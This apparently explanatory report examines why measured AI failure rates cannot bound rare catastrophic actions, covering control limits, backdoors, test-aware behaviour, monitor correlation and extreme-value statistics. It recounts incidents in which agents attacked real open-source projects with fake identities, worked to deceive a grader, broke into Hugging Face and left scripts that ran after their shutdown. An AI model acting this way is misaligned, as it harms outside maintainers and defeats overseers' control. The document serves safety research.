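Making more actions reversible would reduce the number of requests, but exact reversal is hard to achieve. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can't make people forget a message they have read. In tests where a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the old copy erased the colleague's work. In a simulation, saving private files before the agent added text to them removed just one of the 1,904 requests.

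Buhl and colleagues propose much stricter limits for an agent that does AI research. It would work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper. The company would then reset the data centre. To argue that this is safe, they compare the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take with Z, the smallest number that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and at most one in 1,000 is bad, it takes at most about ten bad actions per run on average. If sabotage requires 30, one run falls well short. Three runs could reach that total, so the resets matter. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with them.

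The drawback is that the agent can't use the internet or act in the outside world, so it can't do most of what companies want from agents. Even in research, it isn't given questions that call for value judgements. A second copy can discuss ideas with staff but can't run code.

Buhl and colleagues concede that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, under limits like these, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. But the limits apply to what the agent does, and people may act on the paper it writes. If a paper from the sealed data centre leads a company to believe wrongly that its next model is safe, that single output could have enormous consequences. Buhl and colleagues propose having another version of the model check each paper repeatedly, but they note that these checks might miss claims that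 are true but subtly misleading.

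## Why measured rates do not bound the rarest actions

The low-stakes argument requires that no single decision contributes much of the total harm. Otherwise, an accurate forecast of ordinary misbehaviour can leave out most of the harm. A hospital's AI system might give patients a hundred slightly wrong answers a day for ten years and do less damage than by deleting the patient records and their backups once. The catastrophe could also be a connected series of actions that each look harmless, such as copying a password, opening an account and using both a week later.

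### The number of chances

Popular models act so often that a very small probability per action may still be too large. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that developers may test a model on thousands of examples, while a model in use may process billions of queries a day. If a model answered one billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, and each had the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 36 trillion to keep the yearly risk under 1%. The rarest behaviour that OpenAI's deployment simulations could measure, at one in 200,000, is about 180 million times more common than that.

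That calculation is too strict, because many queries, such as a request for a soup recipe, give a model no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Suppose only one query in ten million gives it that opportunity. The model then gets 36,500 opportunities a year, and the chance that it takes any given one has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. Developers could perhaps test for that if they knew which queries these were and could produce millions more like them, but they usually don't know which queries these are.

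### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a tester runs a model a million times and never sees it do anything disastrous. If the true rate were one in 100,000, this result would be extremely unlikely. But it would occur 37% of the time at a rate of one in a million, 90% of the time at one in ten million, and 99.9% of the time at one in a billion. The tester can therefore barely distinguish a rate of one in a billion from a rate of zero. Over 365 billion queries, a rate of one in a billion would produce about 365 disasters.

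If the tester tries to infer the rare cases from milder, more common ones, many curves will fit the same measurements. Suppose one answer in 1,000 does at least 1 unit of harm, and one in 10,000 does at least 10 units. On one curve through both points, the chance of at least a given amount of harm falls tenfold whenever that amount is multiplied by ten. On another, it falls tenfold with every 9 extra units.

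| Harm of at least | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 units | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 units | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

Both curves fit the two measurements perfectly, but they differ by a factor of a billion at 100 units. Choosing between them requires assuming a shape for the tail, because the measurements don't determine it.

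Two models can have the same measured rates but very different worst actions. For example, model A might be well behaved, and model B might give every answer with the same probability as A except on one in 100 million of the queries people send. Those rare queries might be requests to tidy up a server that holds the only copy of a country's land registry. B would wipe the server, where A would ask for confirmation.

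A million randomly chosen test queries have a 99% chance of including nothing from C. When they include nothing from C, the tests have the same distribution of results for both models, whether they count flattery, invented tool results or anything else. Any formula that estimates the worst action from those results will therefore treat A and B alike, and it will be wrong about at least one of them. With a billion queries a day, B would wipe about ten servers daily. Nothing in the construction limits how harmful B's action could be, so measured rates alone can't supply a bound. (Whether ordinary training is likely to produce a model like B is a separate matter.)

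### Common acts in rare contexts

The probability of a harmful act in a randomly chosen task is a sum over contexts c:

P(act) = Σ P(c) × P(act | c)

A rare context can add very little to this sum even if the model almost always acts harmfully in it. The harmful act then has a low rate in ordinary traffic, and that rate is a poor predictor of what the model will do when the context arises.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a large difference between models in one unusual context. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

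Astra attacked outside software projects in some runs, although nobody had asked it to. It created fake identities to deceive simulated developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code can reach everyone who later installs the software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The GPT-5.5 figure came from a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

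Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have prevented some of these attacks by answering "no", so the 29.2% rate applies to a setting where no person answered.

Astra had looked safer than Sol in ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, Astra drew about 630 serious flags per million tasks and Sol about 1,350. If, for illustration, one task in a million resembled AISI's exercise, such tasks would add only about 0.29 attacks per million tasks for Astra and 0.06 for Sol. Even if Astra attacked every time, its overall rate would still be lower than Sol's. At that frequency, OpenAI's sample of 54,218 tasks would have had only about a 5% chance of including at least one such task.

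An agent's own earlier steps can also create an unusual context. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

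Anthropic later replayed that run from one point in its transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% may overstate how predictable such attacks are in general if Anthropic chose that point because an attack followed it. But the replays show that an attack can be uncommon across whole runs and still be very likely once a run reaches a certain state.

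### Triggers that no test contains

A backdoor is a hidden condition that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model does what the attacker chose when it receives an input that meets the condition, called a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. If the only trigger is one string of 20 lower-case letters, it is one of about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings. A tester who had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 2% chance of finding the trigger.

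In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that cleverer testing may not help either. Their method alters a model so that, roughly speaking, it checks whether its input carries a valid digital signature and changes its output if it does. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but a program can check it without the key. The original and altered models are a version of models A and B. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who lacks the key and can only query the models has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ, even if the tester knows about the danger.

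Inspecting the model doesn't always solve the problem. For certain learning algorithms, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker only has to control the random numbers used in training. These results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and assume a malicious trainer, so they don't show that language models contain such backdoors.

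*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on a more common method of attack, data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the desired bad behaviour. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and an equal number of labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

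This helps a defender who already has examples of the triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, but not one who has only a random sample of ordinary traffic, which may contain none. The same problem arises with triggers nobody planted, such as an unusual combination of a language, a tool and a type of file. Some researchers try to estimate the probability of such cases from the network's internals instead of waiting for one to appear.

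### People who search for failures

A rate measured on ordinary conversations mostly reflects use by people who aren't trying to make the model fail. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in real use. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success and 1,000 people each make 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%.

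People who can learn from their failures need far fewer attempts than people who guess at random. A combination lock with ten dials and ten positions on each has ten billion combinations, but if it clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, 100 tries are enough to open it. A model's partial answers can sometimes give similar feedback by showing which changes to a request brought it closer to working. A success rate of one in ten billion under random sampling may therefore give little protection against someone who searches systematically.

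Agents can search in a similar way without a hostile user. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 turned to the real software project after its first attempts at the exercise failed. An agent that keeps trying different routes to a goal is more likely to find a gap in its safeguards than one that succeeds on its first attempt. Tests of mostly easy tasks will contain few of these searches.

### Tests as a different regime

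A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Let b be the share of rollouts in which it believes this, q_test the probability that it then acts harmfully, and q_real the probability when it believes the situation is real. The behaviour rate is

R = b × q_test + (1 − b) × q_real

Suppose a model never acts harmfully when it believes it is being tested, but does so 1% of the time when it believes the situation is real. If it takes 95% of tests and 5% of real conversations to be tests, the measured rate is 0.05% and the real rate is 0.95%, which is 19 times as high. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero however many tests the developer runs.

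A model that recognises every test has one set of statistics in testing and another in use. Moving from one to the other is better described as a change of regime than as reaching a distribution's tail, which a large enough sample would include. Even two centuries of July temperatures in New York would contain no frost, although frost is common there in January. Similarly, more tests of the same kind would only measure the testing regime more precisely. The developer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence about its behaviour that doesn't depend on whether it detects a test.

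Realistic tests may be getting harder to build. Models already recognise many conventional tests, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. UK AISI has warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. A test for that would need both a realistic task and what looks like a real chance of success.

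Suspicion of a test can also make harmful behaviour more common, for example if a model attacks because it thinks its targets are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, giving invalid reasons for believing the targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

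Astra's rate of 29.2% could be higher or lower than its rate in a comparable real situation. Reading the model's reasoning may not show which. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's monitoring tests, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

### Whether the bulk constrains the tail

Models A and B are artificial, and a critic could object that real networks work differently. The same weights produce a model's ordinary answers and its rarest actions. Unless someone plants a backdoor, a model's behaviour in a new context comes from what it learned in other contexts. Research on emergent misalignment supports this, since fine-tuning on several unrelated kinds of harmful data involved the same directions in the model's activations. The worst cases also grow somewhat regularly as the number of queries increases, and Anthropic found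 that 86% of its forecasts of dangerous answers were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This is a good reason to think ordinary behaviour provides some evidence about rare behaviour, but a measured rate still doesn't put a bound on rare behaviour. The bracket-matching networks had learned different rules despite their perfect training scores, and nobody had planted a trigger in them. Related behaviours can also move in opposite directions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials such as passwords. A forecaster who uses ordinary behaviour to predict rare behaviour therefore needs evidence that the two move together for the behaviour in question, over the range of the forecast.

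### Many steps and many chances to notice

Another objection is that catastrophes usually take many steps, and each step gives someone a chance to notice. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to take over a company's servers, and a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one. The agent would complete all 20 unnoticed about 1.2% of the time. The July incident partly supports this view, because the attack on the software project failed and UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

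Steps that serve one aim aren't independent, and neither are the chances of catching them. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps. In nine cases out of ten, the monitor catches each step with a probability of 20%, but in the remaining case the whole attack takes place on a part of the network that the monitor doesn't cover. The agent then completes the attack undetected about 11% of the time. Someone who measured the average detection rate per step, 18%, and assumed independence would have predicted 1.9%.

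The same mistake can make the attack itself look almost impossible. If each of the 20 steps had a 10% chance regardless of the others, the full series would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the first step has a 10% chance but each later step has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the probability is 1.4%.

The actions in the July incident appear to have been connected. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 18 runs. Some of the clustering may reflect differences between models, since Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

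The agents had already been acting against real people and organisations for a sustained period when AISI discovered the activity, so the quick response still came late. Extra steps protect most when people with different information check different steps, and when at least one check comes before anything irreversible happens.

### When the dangerous act is not rare

A critic could also object that rare events are the wrong thing to worry about. An attack that occurs in 29.2% of runs isn't rare, and a few dozen runs in the right setting would almost certainly reveal it. On this view, the statistics were fine but the testers measured them under the wrong conditions. That is often correct, and when it is, developers should look for contexts in which the model behaves badly and then estimate how often those contexts arise, rather than replay another million ordinary tasks.

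Finding the right context is difficult even when testers know what kind of failure they are looking for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI used lessons from that incident to test whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. AISI also based its tests on recent incidents and removed safeguards, but found Astra more likely than Sol to attack outside targets.

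The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed far fewer attacks, though it still completed some. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both tests also began with a kind of failure that earlier models had already shown. In a statement in Help Net Security, the Institute called finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

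## What failure-free testing shows, and what shared causes do to it

A million tests without a disaster can't show that the rate of disasters is zero, but they can rule out high rates. Suppose each test ends in disaster with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tests go well is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers commonly treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the borderline is

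p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3%, and a million give a bound of three in a million. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The 95% refers to the method's reliability. If a model's true rate is above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 series of n tests will have no failures. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew before testing.

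The rule also assumes that testers report every series they run. Suppose a developer patches a model after each failure and restarts the count from zero. If none of the patches helps and the true failure rate stays at 3/n, the chance of at least one clean series in 20 attempts is 64%.

### Three hundred years of the same traffic

Suppose a model takes N actions a year, and its developer will accept a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe. For small probabilities the yearly chance is about Np, so p can be at most 0.01/N. To establish this with the rule of three, the developer needs 3/n to be no larger than 0.01/N, which means

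n ≥ 300N

That is 300 years of the same traffic without a failure, whether the model has ten users or a billion. Shorter clean records rule out much less:

| Years of traffic without a catastrophe | Yearly chance of one that is only just ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After a year without failures, most people would expect a better result than the first row shows. They may be right, but they would be relying on something other than that year's record.

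Developers can run tests in parallel, so the testing doesn't have to take three centuries. But for a model that answers a billion queries a day, 300N is about 110 trillion tests, which would cost about $110 billion at a tenth of a cent each. If only one query in ten million gives the model an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, about 11 million tests of those queries would be enough. Methods that deliberately sample dangerous cases can reduce the number further. So many tests are needed because the developer can't tolerate even one catastrophe. For low-stakes decisions, the developer can let failures happen and count them.

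### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. They aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the rule of three requires three billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take one computer running day and night about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish reliability at the levels life-critical software needs.

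Butler and Finelli also considered a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model. Failures become rarer as programmers find and fix faults during testing, and a growth model fits a curve to that improvement and extends it. They found that this didn't remove the need for excessive testing either.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

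A company would probably change its driving software many times in those 12.5 years, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Language models change even faster. OpenAI's deployment simulations covered four GPT-5-series models used between August 2025 and March 2026.

Ashmore (2014) was less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worried that safety standards would omit such measurements because they aren't always practical, and that companies that only follow the standards would then miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

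These views are compatible, because how much testing a claim needs depends on how often the system acts. Suppose a shutdown system has to work about once a year, and its owner accepts a 1% chance that it fails. Then N is 1, and 300 clean tests are enough. If a company lets an AI agent use a dangerous tool only ten times a year and accepts the same 1% risk, it needs 3,000 clean tests of realistic uses. Limiting how often an agent can act can therefore make testing feasible when it would otherwise be impossible.

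### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any testing, and update it with the test results. Unlike the rule of three, they can give the probability that the rate is below some level, or that next year will pass without a catastrophe. They can also use other evidence, such as an earlier model's record.

The simplest prior makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the 95% bound is again about 3/n, and the chance that the next n tests will also be clean is about one half. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini drew attention to the second result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows only that a program has run for a year without failing can give it roughly even odds of running for another year without failing.

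Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and lowers the bound only slightly, to about 1.9/n. The prior can matter far more when people think the rate may be exactly zero.

Imagine two analysts who both give a 50% chance that a model will never cause a certain disaster. The first thinks that if the model can cause it, every rate of disaster per rollout is equally likely. The second thinks the rate would then be one in 100 million, because the disaster would need an unusual trigger. The model completes a million test rollouts without causing the disaster. The first analyst is now 99.9999% sure that the rate is zero, and the second is 50.25% sure. The first puts the chance of a disaster in the next 100 million rollouts at about one in a million, and the second puts it at 31%.

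Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly. A million clean tests are very surprising if the rate could be anything, but almost certain if it is one in 100 million, so the second analyst learns almost nothing from them. That analyst would need about 300 million clean tests to be confident. To decide which prior is more sensible, we need evidence about how trained models come to have rare behaviours.

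### Many tests that count as few

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. If testers draw prompts at random from real traffic and run the same model on each, the results are independent given the model's behaviour rate, even though the copies share weights and often instructions. Problems arise when test prompts resemble one another more than real prompts do, or when all the tests share a condition that real use won't always have.

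For example, suppose testers write 100 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 10,000 times, which gives them a million tests. If the wording never affects the outcome, they have effectively run only 100 tests. A clean record then puts an upper bound of about 3% on the share of such scenarios that end in disaster, instead of three in a million.

The general formula uses the correlation r between the results of two tests, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The variance of an average over n tests is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the tests were independent. The average is therefore as precise as one from

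n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent tests, a number called the effective sample size. In the example, two tests from the same scenario have a correlation of 1 and two from different scenarios have a correlation of 0, so the average over all pairs is about 0.01. The formula gives an effective sample size of 100. However many tests people add at that correlation, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, which is also 100.

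(The formula is about the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a clean record shows. If a correlation of 0.01 is spread evenly over all the tests in the way a common model called the beta-binomial assumes, the bound after a million clean tests is about 0.3%. That is better than 3%, but still about a thousand times weaker than the bound for independent tests.)

### When one condition affects every agent

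Correlation also changes how failures are distributed in real use. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents at once, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In one case, they fail independently. In the other, they fail only when a shared condition occurs, such as a misleading message in a common database. That condition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and it makes all the agents fail.

| | Independent failures | One shared condition |
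|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of failures | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least 100 failures | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The failure rate per agent is the same in both cases. If each failure costs a few dollars, the company may prefer the shared condition, since it then usually has no failures. But if a hundred agents acting together could do something one agent can't, nearly all the danger comes from the shared condition.

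The company cannot tell which case applies by testing agents one at a time. To bound the probability of the shared condition at 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 independent failure-free runs of the whole group, or 3.6 million agent runs.

Real systems usually have both independent and shared-cause failures, and even a few shared-cause failures can account for most of the chance that safeguards fail together. In the chemical plant with two relief valves per tank, each valve had a 1% chance of sticking in a year. If the valves failed independently, the chance of both sticking in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, the chance is about 1 in 925.

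### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also fail together because they influence one another, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They describe the incident in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

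OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal repository. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered it could create folders there and used a folder name to ask for help. Other agents found the folder and replied the same way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

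The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead, hundreds worked on ways to deceive the grader, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grading worked.

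Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. In total, 700 agents attacked, which was at most a few percent of all the agents launched. If each agent had independently had a 3.5% chance of attacking, about 19 of the 533 would have attacked, but at least 480 did. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the messages, because agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat.

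The timing suggests that the agents influenced one another. About 20% of those on the board were involved in the attack until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, after which the share rose rapidly to over 90%. When Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.)

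But the agents also had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. Of those 100, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, largely because of the same mistaken belief. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI reports that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that an earlier, unintended message board was available during some of that training.

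Similar agents also had the same ideas separately. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, also about five hours apart. OpenAI had wiped the repository on 6 July, removing all earlier messages, but whatever made the agents likely to write them remained, and they had new boards within about two days.

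Some of what the agents achieved depended on working as a group. For example, an agent is shut down when it submits its answer, so it can't learn about the grading that follows. Several agents therefore left behind scripts that sent information about the grader to the board after the agents had been shut down. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to get information for others. Testing any one agent in isolation could not have shown this behavior.

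The 700 agents provide a great deal of evidence about how an attack spreads once it has started, but they count as only one event in an estimate of how often attacks like this start. There had been earlier signs. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI staff to discover that ExploitGym agents were using the repository as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

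The attack also faded partly because a shared cause stopped many of the agents at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In the UK AI Security Institute's incident in the same month, the 19 unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, partly because Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to check whether differences between models explain all the clustering.

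Mythos 5's 17 actions fell in nine of its 43 runs. If each action had been equally likely to fall in any of those runs, the actions would have been spread over about 14 runs on average, and the chance of nine or fewer would have been less than one in 2,000. The actions were therefore clustered even within one model's runs. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a software project, so clustering is to be expected. That effort included creating several fake identities, which AISI could have counted as one action or as several.

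Counting runs avoids this problem. At least one unauthorised action occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the five other models. Even if we treat those five as a single model, 44 runs without an unauthorised action rule out only rates above about 7%.

But the runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Still, the ten runs provide less evidence than ten incidents on unconnected systems would.

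Both incidents took place in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use. But they show that counting individual agents or actions can greatly overstate the number of independent observations.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Combining different systems can reduce shared failures, for instance by having one company's model monitor another's. Aircraft designers tried something similar when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours.

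Butler and Finelli called this independence assumption "problematic" in a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show by testing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours with both versions running, as many as they would need to show the same failure rate for a single program. Butler and Finelli also judged the non-experimental arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

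Experiments with less reliable programs gave further reason for doubt. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and the programmers had made similar mistakes on them.

Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. They found that when two models both answered wrongly on one widely used set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing randomly among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models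 had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

These were errors on test questions, and models may be less alike in which dangerous actions they miss. If they are similarly alike, a second monitor helps less than it appears to. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. A developer who wants to rely on the lower figure has to test both monitors on the same harmful actions and count how many get past both.

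## Extrapolating from the worst cases seen to worse ones

The rule of three only counts failures, so it treats a test that almost failed the same as one that went perfectly. Suppose two models each pass 1,000 tests. For the first model, no prompt had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful behaviour. For the second, one prompt had a 30% chance, and the model happened to behave well. Both records give the same upper bound of 0.3%, even though the second model was much more likely to fail.

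Even if a river hasn't overflowed its banks in 60 years, engineers who design flood defences can use the highest level it reached in each of those years to help estimate how often it will. They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

### Three kinds of tail

Suppose a quantity exceeds y with probability e^(−y), and we draw it n times independently. The chance that every draw stays below ln n + y is

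(1 − e^(−y)/n)ⁿ

which approaches exp(−e^(−y)) as n grows. The largest draw therefore tends to rise with ln n, but its scatter around that point settles into a fixed shape, the Gumbel distribution.

Other quantities can lead to other shapes, but not to many. The largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima, each from 100 draws. So if the distribution of maxima settles into a fixed shape at all, taking the largest of several maxima has to reproduce that shape, apart from shifting and stretching it. Only three families of distributions have this property, and one formula covers them all:

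P(maximum ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, and each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the typical maximum by the same amount. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and each tenfold increase adds more than the last. Some economists think the costs of climate change have a heavy tail. If ξ is negative, each tenfold increase adds less than the last, and no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ.

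As an invented example, take a river that rises above 5 metres on one day in 100, with a scale of 1 metre at that point. The table gives the level it exceeds on rarer days:

| Shape | One day in 1,000 | One day in 10,000 | One day in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 6.8 m | 8.0 m | 9.2 m |
| ξ = 0 | 7.3 m | 9.6 m | 14.2 m |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.9 m | 12.6 m | 31.5 m |

Someone with a few thousand days of records could hardly tell these rivers apart, but they would need very different walls.

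Engineers usually express rarity as a return period. A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year, so the chance of at least one in a century is 63%.

These estimates require every draw to come from the same distribution. A warming climate violates this requirement unless the statistician lets μ and σ change with greenhouse gas levels. The estimates also require that the draws depend on one another only to a limited extent. Runs of hot days only reduce the number of independent chances a summer has to set a record high, but a drought that lasts for most of the observation period can make the whole dataset unrepresentative. Finally, the sample must already reach into the tail, because the theorem describes the limit as n grows, and some quantities need far more draws than others to get close to that limit.

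### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, temperatures reached 49.6 °C during a heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest and western Canada, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record, according to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024).

*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that fitted the formula above to temperature records from before 2021. Both fits allowed for climate change, but they implied an upper limit that the hottest temperatures of 2021 exceeded, so they gave the heatwave a probability of zero.

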